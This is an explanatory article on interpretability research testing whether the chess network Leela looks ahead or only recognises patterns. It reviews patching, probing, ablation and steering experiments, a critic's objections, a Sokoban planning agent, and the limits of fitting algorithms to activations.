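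The researchers searched 900,000 Lichess puzzles for ones that simple heuristics would not solve. They discarded a puzzle if a network with only 390,000 parameters gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability, so that there was a single line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece.

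The results therefore apply mostly to difficult sacrifices. In a post about the paper, Jenner says that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

For the patching experiment, a program made one small change to each board, such as removing a pawn. It kept changes that made the winning move much worse by Leela's evaluation but barely affected the small network's choice. The researchers then copied the activations of one square at one layer from the changed board into Leela's run on the original board. They measured how far this lowered the log odds of the correct move, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the move's probability.

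In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. So in the knight sacrifice, information stored on h4 affects whether Leela plays the knight to g6, although no piece has moved to h4 yet.

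One attention head, L12H12, often carries this information back to the first move's target square. A head has 4,096 attention entries, one for each ordered pair of squares. Zeroing the single entry that connects the third move's target to the first move's target lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. However, in puzzles where the first two moves go to different squares, those other entries mattered more than the single one, so the head's role may be largely confined to sacrifices.

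Jenner and colleagues found that 78 other heads, out of 360 in total, each mainly connect squares that one type of piece (a knight, bishop or rook) could move between. If the third move puts a rook on some square, the rook heads might compute its possible next moves. To test this, they blocked information flowing out of that square in the rook heads only, except to the rook's original square. They did the same for knights and bishops, using puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the same information in the heads for a different type of piece had little effect.

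Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's target square. It gives each square *y* the score

(*Uh*ᵧ) · (*Vh*₁) + *c*,

where *h*ᵧ is the list of activations on that square, *h*₁ is the list on the first move's target, and the probe learns the matrices *U* and *V* and the constant *c*. After layer 12, the square with the highest score was the right one in 92% of puzzles. With random network weights, the figure was 15%.

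The random control shows that the probe's success depends partly on what Leela learned in training. It is weaker evidence against heuristics, because h4 would also stand out in the activations of a network trained to recognize mating patterns. The choice of puzzles also helped the probe succeed, since Leela solves them all and each has one forced line. But the patching and ablation results support the probe's result by showing that Leela uses information on the same squares to choose its move.

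### Looking ahead or recognizing a longer pattern?

The critic who argued with Jenner about where pattern recognition ends accepted these measurements but explained them differently. A network could learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 often works when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more examples, it would learn exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4. This network would need information about h4, so patching that square would make it play worse too.

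The critic calls this recognizing a *multi-move pattern*. The difference would show up if the opponent had a defense that never appeared in such positions during training, such as moving a bishop back to h6 to block the rook's check. A network that plays through the moves could find this defense from what it has learned about bishops, while one that relies on the pattern would still sacrifice the knight.

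Jenner replied that the attention heads seem to handle future moves in the same way across many kinds of position. This makes it unlikely that the network just stores unrelated patterns. But as the critic pointed out, a pattern recognizer could also use a general mechanism for working out which squares a piece can reach. The piece-movement heads are as consistent with such a pattern recognizer as with a search.

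The critic proposed an experiment to test whether a network looks ahead. Researchers would train a network to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced mate, but leave one tactical theme out of the mate examples. A network that looks ahead should still recognize mates that use that theme, because it could follow its own predicted moves to the final position. Jenner thought a network might pass this test even without looking ahead, because the two outputs would share most of their computation.

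### The critic's tests on composed problems

In September 2024, the critic reported testing Leela on chess problems composed by people, which differ from game positions and usually have solutions that are hard to guess. Of 193,704 problems in a German collection, 1,895 used standard rules, had a solution that Stockfish confirmed, and had exactly one winning first move. Leela chose that move in slightly more than half of the 1,895.

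| If Leela found these solutions by looking ahead | What the critic found |
|---|---|
| It should solve short mates more often than long ones | It solved long mates more often |
| It should be less confident about longer mates | Its estimated chance of winning was about 40% at every length |
| It should be much more confident when it finds the solution | It averaged about 40% on solved mates and 30% on the others |
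| It should expect to win even when far behind in material | Its estimate fell to almost zero when White was too far behind |

The critic took these results as evidence against a substantial role for calculation. Jenner thought many of these problems were too hard for Leela, and that it often chose the right first move only because the move looked natural. His team had used the small network to filter out puzzles like that. He also objected that a narrow set of composed problems can't rule out look-ahead in general.

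The comparison of short and long mates is the weakest of the tests, because the critic himself suspects that composers give short mates more surprising first moves. The confidence results are more interesting, but later data make them harder to interpret. Sandmann and colleagues examined Leela's value output on Lichess puzzles chosen in much the same way as Jenner's. Its estimated chance of winning averaged 63.0% on 23,601 puzzles that it solves and 21.6% on 8,648 that it gets wrong. So on these puzzles, Leela tends to be more confident when it chooses the right move.

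They also found that Leela's estimate for a position is close to the average of its estimates after each legal move, weighted by the probability it gives that move. For the unsolved puzzles, this average was 23.0%, against a direct estimate of 21.6%. Suppose Leela gives the only winning move a 45% probability and spreads the rest over moves that don't win. The puzzle counts as solved if no other move gets more than 45%, but a sensible estimate of the chance of winning would still be only about 45%. The critic's 40% could therefore reflect how Leela split its probability between moves, rather than a failure to compute why the chosen move wins. These data weaken the criticism but don't establish look-ahead, because a network without look-ahead could also have consistent move and value outputs, since both come from the same layers.

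### Seven moves ahead and two lines at once

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares lines. It might instead follow one promising line and, if that turns out badly, fall back on a safe move chosen by a heuristic. In the post, Jenner says he strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but that the team had only anecdotal evidence.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines and then to pairs of lines. Patching the target square of the fifth move, the player's third, had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. Patching that of the seventh move had a small effect, and a probe predicted the square only slightly better than the same probe on a random network. Cruz therefore places the limit of Leela's look-ahead at around seven moves.

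The pattern of effects matters more than the maximum depth. Information about a future move had the most influence when the two moves before it went to the same square, as in a sacrifice and recapture. It had the least when the future move went to the same square as the opponent's reply just before it. Cruz found this order for the third and fifth moves and, less clearly, for the seventh. L12H12 also appears to carry information back from the fifth and seventh moves. These results suggest that Leela reuses a mechanism at several depths, as one would expect from a rule for extending a line. Some types of puzzle don't fit this pattern, though, and another head seems to take over much of L12H12's role when the line doesn't lead to mate.

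It is less clear how Leela handles the opponent's replies. Probes can find the replies' target squares, but patching the squares of the second and fourth moves had no significant direct effect when those squares were distinct from the player's. This result is compatible with minimax. Jenner and colleagues point out that suppressing the opponent's best reply can only make the player's first move look better in minimax, so the correct move should not lose probability. A more informative experiment would suppress the one reply that refutes a tempting mistake. If Leela uses that reply to reject the mistake, suppressing it should make Leela prefer the mistake.

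To study alternatives, Cruz looked for positions where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted with high confidence how both lines would continue. The first and third moves of the two lines had to use four different squares, and neither line could be a quick mate. Only 609 of more than four million Lichess puzzles qualified.

Patching the first-move square of one line made Leela more likely to choose the other line, as expected, since the move probabilities must add up to one. But patching the third-move square of one line often had the same effect. Leela therefore seems to hold information about the continuations of both lines at once, and each continuation affects the choice between the first moves.

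This is the best evidence that Leela compares alternatives by their consequences, but Cruz shows detailed results for groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles each, and the effects are smaller than in puzzles with one line. More importantly, two multi-move patterns could produce the same result. If each pattern needs a certain square to be available, interfering with that square weakens one pattern and favors the other, even if the network never evaluates a future position. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

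### Solutions that Leela finds and then drops

Sandmann and colleagues examined how Leela's choice of move develops from layer to layer. They used a method called the *logit lens*. For each layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed what remained to the part of the network that scores the moves. This produced a separate policy for each layer, and they ran a tournament with these policies.

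| Last layer that contributes (numbered from 0) | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Most of Leela's strength appears in the last few layers, around and after the point where L12H12 passes on information about future moves. In many puzzles, however, an earlier layer ranks the correct move first but the full network does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. In one, the winning rook sacrifice has a probability of 88% after layer 10 but only 12% in the final output, where a cautious rook check gets 40%. For the position after the sacrifice, Leela's value output gives a 97.9% chance of winning.

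They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles that are difficult for a weak network and in which Leela finds the rest of the line once someone has played the right first move. These are the unsolved puzzles in the comparison of win estimates. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

Look-ahead seems to have worked in most of these puzzles. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for patching, patching the third move's target square had a clear effect compared with patching random squares. A probe identified that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

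But an intermediate layer might rank the right move first for reasons other than look-ahead. In another example, the solution is a queen sacrifice that captures a piece, and it already has a probability of 63% after layer 0, long before information about the third move reaches the first move's square. A general preference for captures would explain that. Sandmann and colleagues therefore checked how often the intermediate solution depends on look-ahead. They took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the single L12H12 entry removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other entries in that head. Cutting the corresponding entry in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%, so the two heads partly compensate for each other. The 29.9% and 44.4%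 figures are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. They also don't show how often a heuristic would have found the move anyway.

To find what overrides the solution, Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation terms to measure what each layer's policy favors. Later layers put more weight on the safety of Leela's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats. Using positions from ordinary games, the researchers estimated which change in the activations after layer 13 would reduce the weight Leela gives those threats, and pushed the activations in that direction. This *steering* recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, about 6,200. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with steering solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

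This is good evidence that a preference for safe play causes many of the errors. But with steering, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than uncover solutions Leela has already found. Puzzles often reward bold moves, so a push toward boldness would help even when Leela had not found the solution.

When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so the training target does not explain the network's errors. But positions like these probably never appeared in training, and caution usually works well in ordinary games. Someone who had correctly identified Leela's look-ahead and assumed that it decides the move would have mispredicted thousands of these answers.

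### Plans in a Sokoban agent

An agent trained on a different game provides clearer evidence of planning. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and a careless push can make a level impossible to finish. The network learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for solving levels and no teacher to imitate or search program to help it.

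Bush and colleagues trained simple probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions map the agent's intended route before the agent takes it. The researchers then used the vectors the probes had learned to write a different route into the activations, and the agent often followed it. This is much closer to the test in the fourth condition for search than showing that damage to a square lowers a move's probability, because the researchers replaced one plan with another and predicted what the agent would do.

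The plans also improved with time, since this network is recurrent and can keep refining them from one step to the next. When the researchers made the agent wait a few steps at the start of a level, its plans became more accurate and it solved more levels. The plans grew from both the boxes and the target squares, and the agent could drop a route that didn't work and form another. Bush and colleagues compare this to a search that runs in both directions at once.

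Leela can't spend longer on a hard position, and it learned from a search rather than from rewards for its own play. Because the two networks differ in architecture and training, the comparison doesn't show which difference made planning easier to learn or to detect. It does show that examining a network's internals can provide stronger evidence than it has so far for Leela.

### When several algorithms fit the same activations

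Even the results of a successful patching experiment may fit more than one algorithm. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed this in 2025 with small networks trained on logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found several mutually incompatible algorithms that fit a single XOR network, even though they could examine every unit and test every input.

A hand-built network with three hidden units shows how this can happen. It outputs 1 if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than one half.

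| Inputs | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation is that *h*₁ means "only the first input is 1", *h*₂ means "only the second input is 1", and the network checks whether either is true. Another is that the sum *s* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ means "at least one input is 1", *h*₃ means "both are 1", and the network subtracts *h*₃ from *s*.

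Patching supports both explanations. To test the subtraction account, we can run the network on 1, 0, where *s* is 1 and *h*₃ is 0, and copy in *h*₃ = 1 from the run on 1, 1 while keeping *s* the same. The account predicts an output of 0. Since *s* stays at 1, *h*₁ + *h*₂ has to fall to 0, and the output is 0. Every other patch of this kind also gives the predicted output, as do the patches that test the first explanation.

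The subtraction account passes because the researcher may choose a combination of units to represent "at least one input is 1". In a different 2025 paper, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, without limits on such choices and under fairly mild assumptions, almost any algorithm can be fitted to any network. If the activations still determine the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input, run the proposed algorithm itself and write back activations that produce the desired output. With such a mapping, a researcher could find minimax in a network that only applies the remainder rule. In an experiment, Sutter and colleagues used flexible mappings to fit an algorithm for the missing-name task perfectly to language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

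One reply is to restrict the mapping. If each value in the XOR example must have its own unit, the subtraction account fails, because changing *h*₃ alone never changes the output. But real networks often spread information over many units, so this rule would also reject some correct explanations. A common compromise is to allow only simple linear combinations, but this rules out neither account of the XOR network. Any such restriction is an assumption about how networks store information and needs its own support.

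Another reply is to require an explanation to predict the results of interventions that weren't used to find it. A flexible mapping fitted to one set of patches may fail on new inputs or on changes to other parts of the network, so this test is harder to pass by accident. But it can't distinguish between two explanations that make the same predictions for every permitted intervention, as in the XOR example.

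The evidence of look-ahead in Leela does well by both standards. Because Leela's output layer scores moves by the squares involved, Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores a future move on those squares. Their main ablation changes one attention entry between two named squares, which leaves little room for a clever mapping. The same entry also had an outsized effect in the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had excluded. These results support the specific claim that information about a later move travels to the square of an earlier one and affects the choice of move. Both a search and a multi-move pattern recognizer could contain such a route, so confirming it many times doesn't show which one Leela implements.

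### Leela and the four conditions

| Condition for search | Evidence in Leela | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Represents future states | Probes find the squares of future moves, and patching shows that some of them matter | Met in part: moves, not whole positions |
| Produces them with a transition rule | Piece-movement heads, and similar effects at several depths | Plausible but not established |
| Evaluates at least two alternatives through them | Continuations of two lines affect the choice between them | Some evidence from a small set of puzzles |
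| Chooses by that comparison | Look-ahead affects many choices, but Leela overrides it in the forgotten puzzles | Not reliably met; no direct test of the comparison |

The evidence does not meet the first condition because it covers only the squares of a knight sacrifice and a rook check, which are a small part of the position that follows. The network might not need to store the rest separately, since most pieces stay where they are. Jenner says the team first thought of probing for future positions, but it wasn't clear which of several possible futures the probe should look for, or how Leela would represent it. The experiments may therefore have found moves and not positions as much because of the method as because of the network.

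Testing the second condition would require new combinations of familiar moves, such as the bishop's return to h6 if training never included that defense against this mate. Researchers would need to control the training data to be sure the combination was new. They could then check whether information about the defense appears on the right squares and reaches the first move by the same route as in ordinary puzzles.

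To test the third and fourth conditions, researchers would need to find the activations that represent how good the end of a line is, not just where its moves go. With three candidate moves, lowering the evaluation of the best line should make Leela choose the second-best move, and lowering the evaluation of that move's line as well should make it choose the third. A pattern recognizer might also pass some of these tests, but it would need a separate score for each line that behaves like an evaluation of the line's outcome, and it would then be doing much of what the conditions require.

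A failed experiment would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because Leela might store evaluations in a form the researchers didn't try, or compare lines of play only in rare positions. But even a successful experiment would not reveal a compact statement of Leela's goal inside the network. Jenner expects any search in Leela to rely on many chess-specific heuristics, and he doubts that researchers could redirect it toward a different goal by changing one part.
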